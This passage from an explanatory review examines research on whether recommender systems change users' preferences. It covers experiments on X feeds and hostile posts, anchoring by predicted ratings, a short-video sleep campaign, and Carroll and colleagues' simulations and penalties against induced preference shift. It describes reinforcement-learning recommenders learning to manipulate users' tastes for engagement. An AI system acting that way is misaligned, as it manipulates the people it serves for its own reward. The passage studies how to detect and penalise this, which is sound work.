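The researchers acknowledge that half an hour of video on a single issue is a poor test of what years of personalised recommendations might do. They also can't rule out effects on a small group of susceptible people, or from YouTube's recommender before the company changed it in 2019. But their results are evidence against the idea that a modest slant quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. They cite a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched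 without detectably changing their attitudes.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Affective polarisation did change when researchers altered people's exposure to hostile political posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For you" feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

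After three days of normal feeds, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. The researchers estimate that changes of this size normally take about three years in the United States. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

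The effect was on an attitude, and it appeared both when the researchers reduced exposure and when they increased it, which complicates the idea that only turning something on has an effect. One expert told Science Media Centre Spain that the study helps reconcile earlier findings, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warned against generalising from the most heated part of an election campaign. The researchers included only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics.

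A larger and longer study found a smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to see either their normal Facebook, X and Reddit feeds or one of five alternative rankings for six months. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effects on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

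### When the predicted rating changes the rating

Most of what recommenders choose is entertainment, which is a more natural place than politics to look for changes in taste. The laboratory evidence on entertainment concerns a much simpler kind of influence, the predicted rating that many services have displayed beside each item, such as "we think you'll give this four stars". Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people then give.

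In three controlled experiments, two of them with television programmes, people's own ratings moved towards the predicted rating they were shown, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The shift was roughly proportional to how far the prediction had been distorted.

Anchoring could make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half. The system's error appears to be half a star when it was a whole star. If the rating goes into the training data, the system also overestimates how much the viewer likes this sort of programme.

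The experiments measured the ratings people reported around the time of watching. A higher rating may mean that someone enjoyed the programme more, or only that they were unsure what number to give and copied the one on the screen. Later, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) cited evidence that recommendations also affect economic behaviour, and tested in the laboratory whether different ways of displaying ratings could reduce the bias. Another laboratory study, *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, compared the anchoring caused by personalised predictions with that caused by other customers' average ratings, which online shops commonly display. None of these studies establishes a lasting change in what people like.

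### Did any of these systems learn to influence people?

The influence claim is therefore true in some settings. X's algorithm changed some political opinions, hostile posts made people colder towards the other party, and predicted ratings changed the ratings people gave. But in most of these experiments the researchers decided what to show, so we can't tell from them what a recommender would learn to show to increase its reward. Only the comparisons between algorithmic and chronological feeds tested the platforms' own algorithms, and they measured the effects of finished systems without examining how training had produced them.

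X's algorithm could have come to favour conservative activists in several ways. Their posts may have attracted many likes and replies, which would be enough for a myopic system to promote them. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Elon Musk's preferences may also have played a part, although an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before he bought the platform. Or training may have favoured these posts because people whose opinions shifted used X more afterwards. Only this last explanation would support the learned-strategy claim, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the others. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose when the algorithm was turned on, but that doesn't show that the change in opinions caused any of the rise in engagement.

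The re-ranking experiments give some reason to doubt that making people more hostile increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, and hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. In Stray and colleagues' study, less polarising rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. But platforms with millions of users in each test act on gains as small as 0.1%, and an experiment on 1,256 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

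## How can a shifted preference be told from one merely discovered?

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign of short clips in which 28 celebrities reminded viewers that it was late and they should get some sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

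According to the researchers, some users already liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated. Their responses to the clips revealed this, and the recommender then showed them more of what they liked. This explanation doesn't require anyone's preferences to have changed. The X users who followed activists' accounts after using the algorithmic feed may likewise have enjoyed activists' posts all along.

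### One extra video

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the campaign, which ran from April 29 to May 6. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder clip, making a clip more likely, but not certain, to appear. The bonus stopped once the user had received one clip, so the campaign added at most one video per person to the roughly 400 a typical user sees each day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group.

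About 18.5% of the campaign group received a clip, against 2.3% of the control group, so the average effects include many people who never saw one. Among people who received a clip because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage probably overstates how much these people changed, because it compares their increase with average late-night use across all users, including those asleep by 1 a.m., whereas the people who received clips were already up.

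Late-night use was 6.9% higher than in the control group in the week after the campaign and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use was a little under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. The clips may have worked on a few people, since late-night use fell slightly among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, although this result was only marginally significant.

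Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration, meaning that the campaign supplied responses the recommender had been missing. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos shows them few such videos, so it gets few responses that could correct the mistake. If retraining is costly, or if the system updates only after a strong enough signal, the mistake can last indefinitely.

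### Testing the explanation

The recommender's choices were still different after the bonus ended, as expected if it had learned something. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the campaign group than in the control group. The share was 2.5% larger for anime and 2.4% smaller for books. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign.

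The clips might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at the proportion of recommended videos that people played. Advertising should have raised it most in categories related to celebrities, but it rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. They attribute this to the recommender choosing better videos within each category. They also found no change in how long people watched live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select. That time should have risen if the clips had made people fonder of the whole platform. The researchers accept that these tests do not completely rule out advertising.

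Some of the evidence fits their explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the recommender had discovered a neglected taste for celebrities. The recommender may instead have learned about a broader taste for light entertainment. Or people may watch more games and anime late at night, in which case the extra late-night use would have changed the mix by itself. The researchers also expected the largest effects among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

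### Would a real change in taste look different?

Suppose someone wants to watch ten celebrity videos a day but the feed shows five. If the campaign leads the recommender to show ten, the recommender has discovered a preference the person already had. Suppose instead that the person wanted only five at first, and the recommender began showing ten after the clips had shifted that preference. The logs could look much the same in both cases, with more celebrity videos, more time in the app and an effect that outlasts the campaign.

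The paper's formal model leaves out the second case. It describes a user's preference for celebrity content as a fixed number $\theta$, and the amount of such content in the feed as $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1. The match between them is

$$1 - (\theta - \lambda)^2$$

and people use the app more when the match is better. Since $\theta$ never moves, the campaign can have a lasting effect only by bringing $\lambda$ closer to it. The model shows that discovery could produce the observed result, but it can't tell us whether discovery is more likely than change.

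If the recommender only discovered a person's taste, they would have been as willing to watch the same video before the campaign as after it, whereas if their taste changed, they would be more willing afterwards. The proportion of recommended videos that people played comes close to measuring this willingness, but the recommender chose those videos and may have got better at choosing, so a higher proportion could mean better picks or keener viewers.

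Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion should wear off once the clips stop, which is reasonable for the direct effect of a thirty-second clip. But the recommender went on showing people more games and anime for eight weeks, so people may have first discovered that they liked these and then grown fonder of them as they saw more.

The platform could have improved the experiment by ending it with the same randomly chosen videos for both groups, so that better recommendations could not explain any difference in what they played. It could also have kept the responses of half the campaign group out of the recommender's training data and live inputs. If late-night use returned to normal in that half, the recommender's learning must have sustained the increase in the other half. If it stayed high, the viewers' habits had probably changed, though their tastes may not have.

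Without these additions, the experiment is good evidence that a recommender's learning can help make a small, temporary change last, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone's preferences shifted.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Logs record what users chose from the items they were shown. Those choices also depend on things like attention, mood and the other items in the list, so the logs don't show preferences directly. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues proposes a way to estimate preferences from such logs and to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would shift them.

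The method starts with an assumption about how people choose. If $u_t$ is the user's preferences, $s_t$ the slate and $x$ a type of item, then

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^{\top} u_t}$$

$P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items of type $x$, and $x^{\top} u_t$ is their value to the user. $\beta$ determines how reliably users choose what they value most. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random from the slate. If a slate is half chess videos and half cooking videos, and the user values chess one unit more than cooking, they choose chess 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time when $\beta = 2$.

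Next, the researchers train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on past slates and choices. For each point in a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over what the user's preferences will be at the next step. The choice rule converts this into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

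Training compares the prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Because the training data don't include true preferences, the network learns to output whatever preferences would make the recorded choices likely under the assumed rule.

The trained network can then be used to forecast a user's preferences under the new recommender. The network estimates the user's next preferences from their history, the recommender picks a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice. The program adds the slate and choice to the history and repeats the process as many times as needed. Averaging many such runs gives the forecast.

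That forecast starts with users as they are now, after earlier recommenders have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer someone's initial preferences from their later choices. They can then estimate how the same person's preferences would have developed if a different recommender had chosen the slates from the beginning.

### How well did the estimates work?

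Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because only a simulation lets them check an estimated preference against the true one. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and it tends to drift towards the preferences the user expects the feed to satisfy. The researchers trained the networks on 7,500 histories, each ten steps long, and tested them on another 2,500.

Exact inference uses the true rules for how users' preferences change, so no method could do better on average with the same histories. The network had to learn about those changes from choices alone, but it predicted the next step's preferences almost as well.

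The researchers then gave the network a wrong choice rule, in which $\beta$ took incorrect values for some preferences. The estimates were still close to those from exact inference, but making the rule more wrong worsened both the estimates and the predictions of choices. A company can check predicted choices against real ones, even though it can't check predicted preferences, so it could try several rules and keep the one that predicts choices best.

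But this error was fairly mild, because the wrong rule had the same form as the right one and differed only in $\beta$. Real people might click on a video for reasons the formula leaves out, such as their friends being in the thumbnail or everything else on the screen being worse.

Good predictions of choices do not guarantee good estimates of preferences because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In the chess example, suppose someone goes from choosing chess 73% of the time to choosing it 88% of the time. Their preference for chess may have doubled in strength, or it may have stayed the same while they became more decisive. A researcher who assumes that decisiveness ($\beta$) is constant will report a shift in preferences, while one who lets it vary may report none. This ambiguity caused no trouble in the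 simulation because the network's representation of preferences happened to suit the simulated users.

The method also does not automatically separate discovery from change. When someone clicks on a chess video, the network may raise its estimate of their preference for chess because the click revealed an existing taste or because watching chess tends to create one. The network that works backwards could help. Its estimate of how much the person liked chess at the start should rise with later choices if the recommender had only discovered the taste, but stay low if the taste was new. This works only if the early slates contained some chess for the person to accept or ignore. Before the sleep campaign, many users may have seen too few celebrity videos for anyone to make the comparison.

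### What old logs leave out

The same gap makes it risky to predict a new recommender's effects from an old one's logs. If the old system showed chess only to people who already liked it, the logs contain no evidence of how a month of chess recommendations would affect other users. A neural network will still produce a forecast for those users, but only by extrapolating from chess fans.

Carroll and colleagues tested their network on a recommender that had not produced the training data. They used it to predict how preferences would change, across 1,000 users, under a recommender that shows a random mix of everything. The forecast resembled what happened, but the task was made easier because half the training histories came from a policy that showed that same mix 80% of the time. According to the paper, both of the old policies picked slates at random without looking at the user's earlier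 responses, whereas deployed recommenders use those responses to choose what to show. Accuracy was somewhat lower on the harder task of estimating how particular users would have developed under the random recommender from the start.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. If a platform shows chess to a random sample of users, those who see it will on average have the same initial tastes as those who don't. Any later difference in what the two groups choose must come from the exposure. Random slates also fill gaps in the data by including items that the recommender would never have picked, but some people get worse recommendations for a while.

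A randomised experiment can show that a month of chess videos caused people to choose more chess, but not whether their preferences changed. They might have acquired a taste for chess, learned the rules or found a presenter they like. To tell which of these happened, researchers also need a rule relating preferences to choices, or a separate measure such as a survey.

### Can a metric identify manipulation?

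Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding or Manipulation* that a recommender may get more clicks because it has learned its users' preferences better or because it exploits their psychological weaknesses. To distinguish these, they measure the preferences of simulated users before any recommending begins. The users score every item in the catalogue one at a time, so that neighbouring items and earlier recommendations cannot affect the scores. The recommender then trains on these users and interacts with them.

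Zhu and colleagues say that a recommender is manipulating users if they click more but a smaller share of their clicks goes to items they originally favoured. A separate measure, Preference Shift, is how far the users' unbiased scores move in the long run. In four simulated environments, recommenders that did better on standard measures such as clicks also tended to do worse on the manipulation measures. Recommenders that used a user's recent behaviour changed preferences more than those that did not.

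Using both measures makes sense because clicks can rise without any change in preferences. In one case, a recommender exploited people's tendency to choose an item when a similar but worse one appears in the same list. A plain jacket, for example, looks better beside an ugly one. The list influences which jacket a person chooses, but their taste in jackets may be the same the next day.

However, the share of clicks on favourites can mislead. Suppose someone clicks on eight favourites and two other items, and then, with a better recommender, on twelve favourites and twelve others. The share falls from 80% to 50%, although the person has found more of what they originally liked. They may also enjoy some of the other items more than they would have predicted. In a simulation the initial scores are correct by definition, but real people cannot rate a whole catalogue, and they often misjudge what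 they will enjoy.

Recommenders trained on data from a more manipulative system tended to be more manipulative. The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), reports that more powerful models were more sensitive to this. A company that trains a new recommender on logs from its old one could therefore carry over the old one's manipulative behavior, even if it changes the objective.

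Outside simulations, researchers must rely on the data users leave behind. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder over time for people to change their preferences, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. The measure showed a highly significant rise over time among the users analysed. The paper cautions that the sample may be biased and that Barrier-to-Exit may not capture how hard it is to change preferences. The trend is also ambiguous, because the measure could rise if users' tastes had become more settled on their own.

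Calling any such change manipulation requires a further judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns against treating every significant change in preferences as manipulation, and notes that deciding whether a change was harmful involves a debate about values. Even when a metric shows that people now choose differently from before, we can't tell from it whether they are worse off.

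### An experiment that could detect a learned strategy

Showing that a recommender learned to change its users' tastes because doing so increased its reward requires more than proof that it changed them. It requires comparing the recommender with $\pi'$, the policy trained as if recommendations did not affect preferences, as Kasirzadeh and Evans propose. Nobody can train $\pi'$ on real people, because recommendations will affect their preferences. But a company could approximate the comparison in simulation and then test the result on users.

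Engineers would fit a model of users to logs that include many randomly chosen recommendations. They would then train some recommenders on simulated users whose preferences respond to what they see, and others on simulated users whose preferences change at the same average rate regardless of what they see. Given the same user histories, the two sets of recommenders should make similar choices unless influencing users improves performance on the training objective. Each set would need several training runs, because two runs of the same procedure can differ by chance and, under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a single differing recommendation counts as exploitation.

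The simulation might reveal a suspicious pattern, as when the simulated policy showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. Engineers could check whether the deployed recommender does the same, then randomly withhold those recommendations from some users for a couple of months. Afterwards, they would show everyone the same random items to see whether the recommendations had changed what people choose. They would also need to find that the people whose choices had changed went on to engage more.

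A myopic recommender could pass all these tests by accident, so the engineers would also need to retrain the deployed system without credit for the later gain. They could do this by replacing each person's later engagement in the training data with that of similar people who, by random assignment, had not received the suspicious recommendation. If the retrained system stopped making such recommendations, while ordinary retraining left them in place, that would be strong evidence that the system had learned to make them because of their delayed effects. It would not quite prove that those effects worked through preferences, since a recommendation can also raise later engagement by relieving boredom. The results on random items would help to separate the two explanations, especially if the engineers waited long enough for boredom to pass.

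If a platform could identify users whose tastes stay the same under the suspicious recommendations, they would provide a further check, as the centrists did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. A system that had learned to use influence should gain little from showing those recommendations to these users.

Each group in the experiment would need its own recommender, trained only on that group's data. Otherwise, what the system learned from one group would affect what it showed the other. Luo and colleagues point out that this may have happened in the sleep experiment, where both groups shared a model, and that it would have made the measured effects too small.

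Only the platforms could run such an experiment, and they may have little reason to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* mentions perverse incentives, since a company that ran it might have to publish evidence against its own product.

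## How well does penalising preference shift work?

A company can try to discourage its recommender from shifting users' preferences without first proving that it has learned to do so. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the training reward whenever users' preferences move away from a path the engineers trust. Carroll and colleagues designed and tested such a penalty in their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, and most of the evidence on how well it works comes from their simulation.

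"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" uses a few trusted "safe shifts" as a baseline and treats large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad shift. This is deliberately cautious. The method penalises a recommender for turning someone into an opera lover who would not otherwise have become one, even if that person is glad of the change.

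### Three versions of the same user

The penalty needs a measure of how far a user's preferences have moved from a safe shift. Carroll and colleagues use

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ selects the slates, and $u_t^{\pi}$ represents the user's preferences at that step. $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ represents the preferences the same user would have had after a safe shift, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Each product is the value of the chosen item to one version of the user, so the distance is large when users choose items they would not have valued after a safe shift.

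The researchers measure preference shift against two baselines. The first is no shift at all, so that $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is always the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. They call this very crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The second is natural preference shift, written $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, which is how the user's preferences would have developed under random recommendations. Ideally they would compare users with people who could consider the whole catalogue at once, but nobody can do that. Random recommendations may not be a good standard, but they at least remove the recommender's control over what people see.

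The new objective is engagement minus both distances:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{rnd}}_{0:T})$$

The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ determine how much each distance counts. Since the value of the item to the present user appears in all three terms, the objective simplifies to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1 (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_0 + \nu_2 (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

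The experiments gave all three values equal weight, which is equivalent to setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. The system then maximises the total value of users' choices under three sets of preferences: their present ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had under random recommendations.

Suppose a recommender can either turn a cooking fan into a chess fan and show them chess, or leave their tastes alone and show them cooking. With invented values, one video scores as follows:

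| Value of the chosen video to | Convert the user, show chess | Leave the user alone, show cooking |
|---|---|---|
| The user as they now are | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The user as they were at first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The user after random recommendations | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Converting the user gives higher engagement (first row), but leaving them alone gives the higher total. The penalty only lowers the total for conversion, so converting the user would still give the higher total if, once converted, they valued each chess video at more than 1.8.

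The measure can also be negative, unlike an ordinary distance. Suppose the user has already become a chess fan and now values a cooking video at only 0.1. The other two versions of the user still value it at 0.8 and 0.7, so showing it gives a total score of 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 for chess. Both distances are negative even though the user's tastes have changed a lot. A system can therefore improve its score either by leaving tastes alone or by catering to tastes the user no longer has.

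### Users who could be made predictable

In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. Users' preferences start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and the catalogue has equal amounts of content in every direction.

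In the model, what users see changes what they expect to see. If a slate is 60% chess and 40% cooking, they expect about 77% chess from then on, because the model exaggerates whatever was most common. They then tend to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy, although they weight their present preferences nine times as heavily as the new ones they are considering. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

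Users in some parts of the circle also choose more consistently than others. Their consistency, $\beta$, has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user who values chess one unit more than cooking picks chess from an even mix 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta = 4$. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users near 270°. This builds Russell's argument into the simulation, since the recommender benefits from making users more predictable.

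With random recommendations, users' preferences drifted mostly towards 80°, whereas the unpenalised reinforcement learning system moved them to 270°. A video at 270° is worth −0.77 to a user at 130° and −0.98 to one at 80°, so the change should show up on both measures.

To make training easier, Carroll and colleagues limited the recommenders to six slates, each with a broad spread of content around a different direction. None was the even mix that defines natural shift, so the penalised system could not simply copy the random recommender. But the recommenders also received estimates of each user's initial, current and natural preferences, which was a large advantage. The paper notes that this information would not change the best policy, but it should have made a good one easier to find.

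### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues trained reinforcement learning systems (discount factor 0.99) and myopic systems (discount factor 0), each with and without the penalty. The table gives totals over a simulated user's history, averaged across 1,000 histories. For these results, they trained the systems on the true simulated users and calculated the scores using the true rules for how preferences change.

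| Value of chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| To initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| To preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Three-part score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

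Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic system. But the items its users chose had almost no value under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Adding the penalty cut reinforcement learning's engagement by about 30% and raised its three-part score from 6.33 to 16.05.

With the penalised system, users chose items worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but 5.28 by their current ones. The two values would be equal if no one's preferences had changed, so preferences did shift, and part of the system's score came from serving users' initial preferences.

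### Was the score a fair test?

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised systems to maximise the three-part score, so a high score for those systems mainly shows that the training worked. The evidence would be more convincing if the penalised system also did well on a measure of unwanted influence that was not in its objective. The researchers also plot users' preferences over time, and these stay closer to the initial and natural preferences under the penalised system. The plots are a useful check on the formula, but they use the same two baselines as the score.

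The comparison between the two unpenalised systems is fairer, because neither was trained on the score. Reinforcement learning scored well below the myopic system, and the plots show that it also concentrated users much more tightly in one part of the circle. The score can therefore be used to identify the system that moved users further.

The simulation can't show whether that system moved people somewhere worse. Directions on a circle have no meaning, so ending up at 270° is no worse in itself than ending up at 80°. Carroll and colleagues judge the shift to 270° potentially concerning and ask how it would look if the circle represented political views.

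They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may lack this property. This was reasonable, because a remedy can only be tested where the problem occurs. The results therefore show the penalty working against a strong incentive in a small simulation, but they are a poor guide to how much difference it would make on a real platform.

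Some other features of the simulation probably helped the penalty work well. No item can be worth more than 1 to anyone, which limits the reward for converting a user, whereas a real convert might watch for three extra hours a day. Users must also choose something from every slate. If they could close the app, a system that kept serving their old tastes might lose them, and the penalty would reduce engagement more. The standard errors are all below 0.1, but they measure only the variation between simulated histories, and a second training run might have produced a different policy.

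### What does the penalty cost?

Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Few companies would agree, since companies act on gains of a fraction of a percent.

Still, a company would be unlikely to lose anything like 30%, because real recommenders probably gain much less from shifting preferences than the simulated one did. In the simulation, most of the engagement that the penalised system gave up was engagement the unpenalised one had gained by moving users to 270°. In tests on real platforms, training that looks further ahead has typically raised engagement by about 1% or less, and some of that gain presumably came from serving people better.

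How much engagement a company would lose also depends on the system it uses now. The penalised reinforcement learning system got only about 8% less engagement than the unpenalised myopic system. When Carroll and colleagues added the penalty to the myopic system, engagement rose from 5.71 to 6.20, because the penalty changed which slates the system showed and the new slates happened to lead to more engagement later. The researchers warn that a myopic system pursues the penalised objective greedily and can behave somewhat arbitrarily, so this gain is not reliable.

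Because the list of safe shifts is incomplete, the penalty also discourages harmless and welcome changes. A strict version would give a music service a reason not to introduce people to music they might grow to love. This drawback does not appear in the table, and the simulation includes no welcome changes of this kind, so it can't show how many a real penalty would prevent. Carroll and colleagues also report results only for equal weights on the three values, so it is unclear whether a lighter penalty could have prevented most of the shift while giving up much less engagement.

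### When the penalty relies on estimates

A real company would have to train the recommender on a user model learned from its logs and calculate the penalty from that model's estimates. At every step, the model would need to estimate what each user would now prefer if they had seen random recommendations from the start.

Carroll and colleagues also tested this by training reinforcement learning systems on a learned user model. They scored the systems using both the true preferences and the model's estimates of them.

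| | True users, no penalty | True users, penalised | Learned model, no penalty | Learned model, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| True three-part score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Estimated three-part score | 8.91 | 14.87 | 7.17 | 15.15 |

The column headings show which users each system trained on. The penalised system trained on the learned model scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, nearly as much as the penalised system trained on them directly. Errors in the model did more harm without the penalty. Of the two unpenalised systems, the one trained on the model got less engagement than the one trained on the true users, and its three-part score was about half as high.

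This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because a company could follow the same procedure without first trying a manipulative system on its customers. But the model's estimates were much too high for the systems that it is most important to detect. It estimated a score of 8.91 for the unpenalised system trained on true users, whose true score was 6.33. It also estimated that the chosen items were worth 1.28 to users' initial selves and 2.05 to their selves after random recommendations, when the true values were negative (−0.08 and −1.09). A company that investigated any recommender with a negative estimated value would have missed this one.

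The error may come from the training data. The old policies showed slates without regard to the user's responses, so the logs probably contained few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily towards 270°. A model trained on few examples of strong shifts is likely to underestimate them.

The estimates correctly ranked penalised systems against unpenalised ones trained on the same users, but those scores were very far apart. The two penalised systems had closer scores, and the estimates put them in the wrong order (15.15 and 14.87, against true scores of 15.52 and 16.05), although Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates ranked the systems correctly. The paper gives no estimated scores for the myopic systems. It is therefore unclear whether a learned model could be used to distinguish a somewhat manipulative recommender from a slightly better one, which is the kind of comparison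 an engineer would usually face.

All of this would be harder with real users. The researchers expect real preferences to depend on people's beliefs about the world as well as their expectations of the feed, so a model might need much more data, and of more varied kinds. They also use "preferences" to mean tendencies to choose one thing over another at a given moment, which may miss what people want over the long term. Someone who scrolls through celebrity gossip every night but wishes they read novels would count as preferring gossip.

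### Other baselines and harder limits

Since 2022, control theorists have studied a similar penalty mathematically. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, the baseline is the set of opinions, $x_{\text{eq}}$, that users would eventually settle on if they influenced one another but had no recommender. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between that baseline and their present opinions, $x$:

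$$J_{\text{D}} = (x - x_{\text{eq}})^{\top} W_{\text{D}} (x - x_{\text{eq}})$$

Here $W_{\text{D}}$ contains the weights for each user and topic. This baseline is a fixed endpoint, unlike natural preference shift. If a user would take ten years to reach it unaided, the recommender is penalised now because they haven't reached it yet, so it has a reason to speed up the change.

The paper's main contribution is to show how strong the penalties have to be. If the weights are the same for every user and topic, the problem is certain to have a stable solution when

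$$w_{\text{D}} + w_{\text{P}} > \frac{w_{\text{EN}}^2}{4 w_{\text{EX}}}$$

where $w_{\text{D}}$ is the weight on departures from the baseline, $w_{\text{P}}$ the weight on polarisation, $w_{\text{EN}}$ the weight on engagement and $w_{\text{EX}}$ the weight on how forceful the recommendations are. If $w_{\text{EX}}$ is 1 and $w_{\text{EN}}$ is 2, the two penalties on the left must add up to more than 1. Doubling the engagement weight to 4 raises this to more than 4. A company that doubled its reward for engagement and also doubled these two penalties could therefore lose the guarantee, unless it raised the weight on forcefulness as well.

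One example in the paper lies exactly on the threshold. In that example, the best policy is to keep showing users positions more than twice as strong as their own. Users' opinions then grow stronger without limit, but the engagement reward exactly cancels the penalties, so there is no net loss in the objective.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* adds a penalty on the gap between the system's recommendations and the user's current opinion. With an engagement weight of 4, a forcefulness weight of 1 and other penalties adding up to 3.5, the condition above fails, but adding this penalty with a weight of 2 restores the guarantee. The penalty would do little to prevent a gradual shift, though, because a recommender that moves someone in small steps always stays close to their current opinion, even if that opinion ends up far from where it began.

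These calculations assume that the platform knows every user's opinions and how users influence one another. In a later paper, Mariano and Frasca partly relax this assumption by designing recommenders that choose content for each person using only some users' opinions. They find a trade-off between performing well and using less of the network. All of this work is theoretical or simulated.

Another approach is to replace the penalty with a limit. Under a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh the penalty for any shift, as with the convert who values chess at more than 1.8. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a hard limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. No amount of engagement would justify exceeding it. The paper also proposes limits on other effects, such as conflict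 between a person's momentary wants and their long-term commitments.

Their paper is a proposal without experiments. A limit on preference shift needs the same uncertain estimates of preferences as a penalty, and also a number for how much shift is too much, which they leave open. But they usefully distinguish what an algorithm chooses from how designers present it. A penalty in the training objective affects only the algorithm's choices. If autoplay, rather than the choice of videos, turns an occasional viewer into a habitual one, penalising the recommender may not change much.

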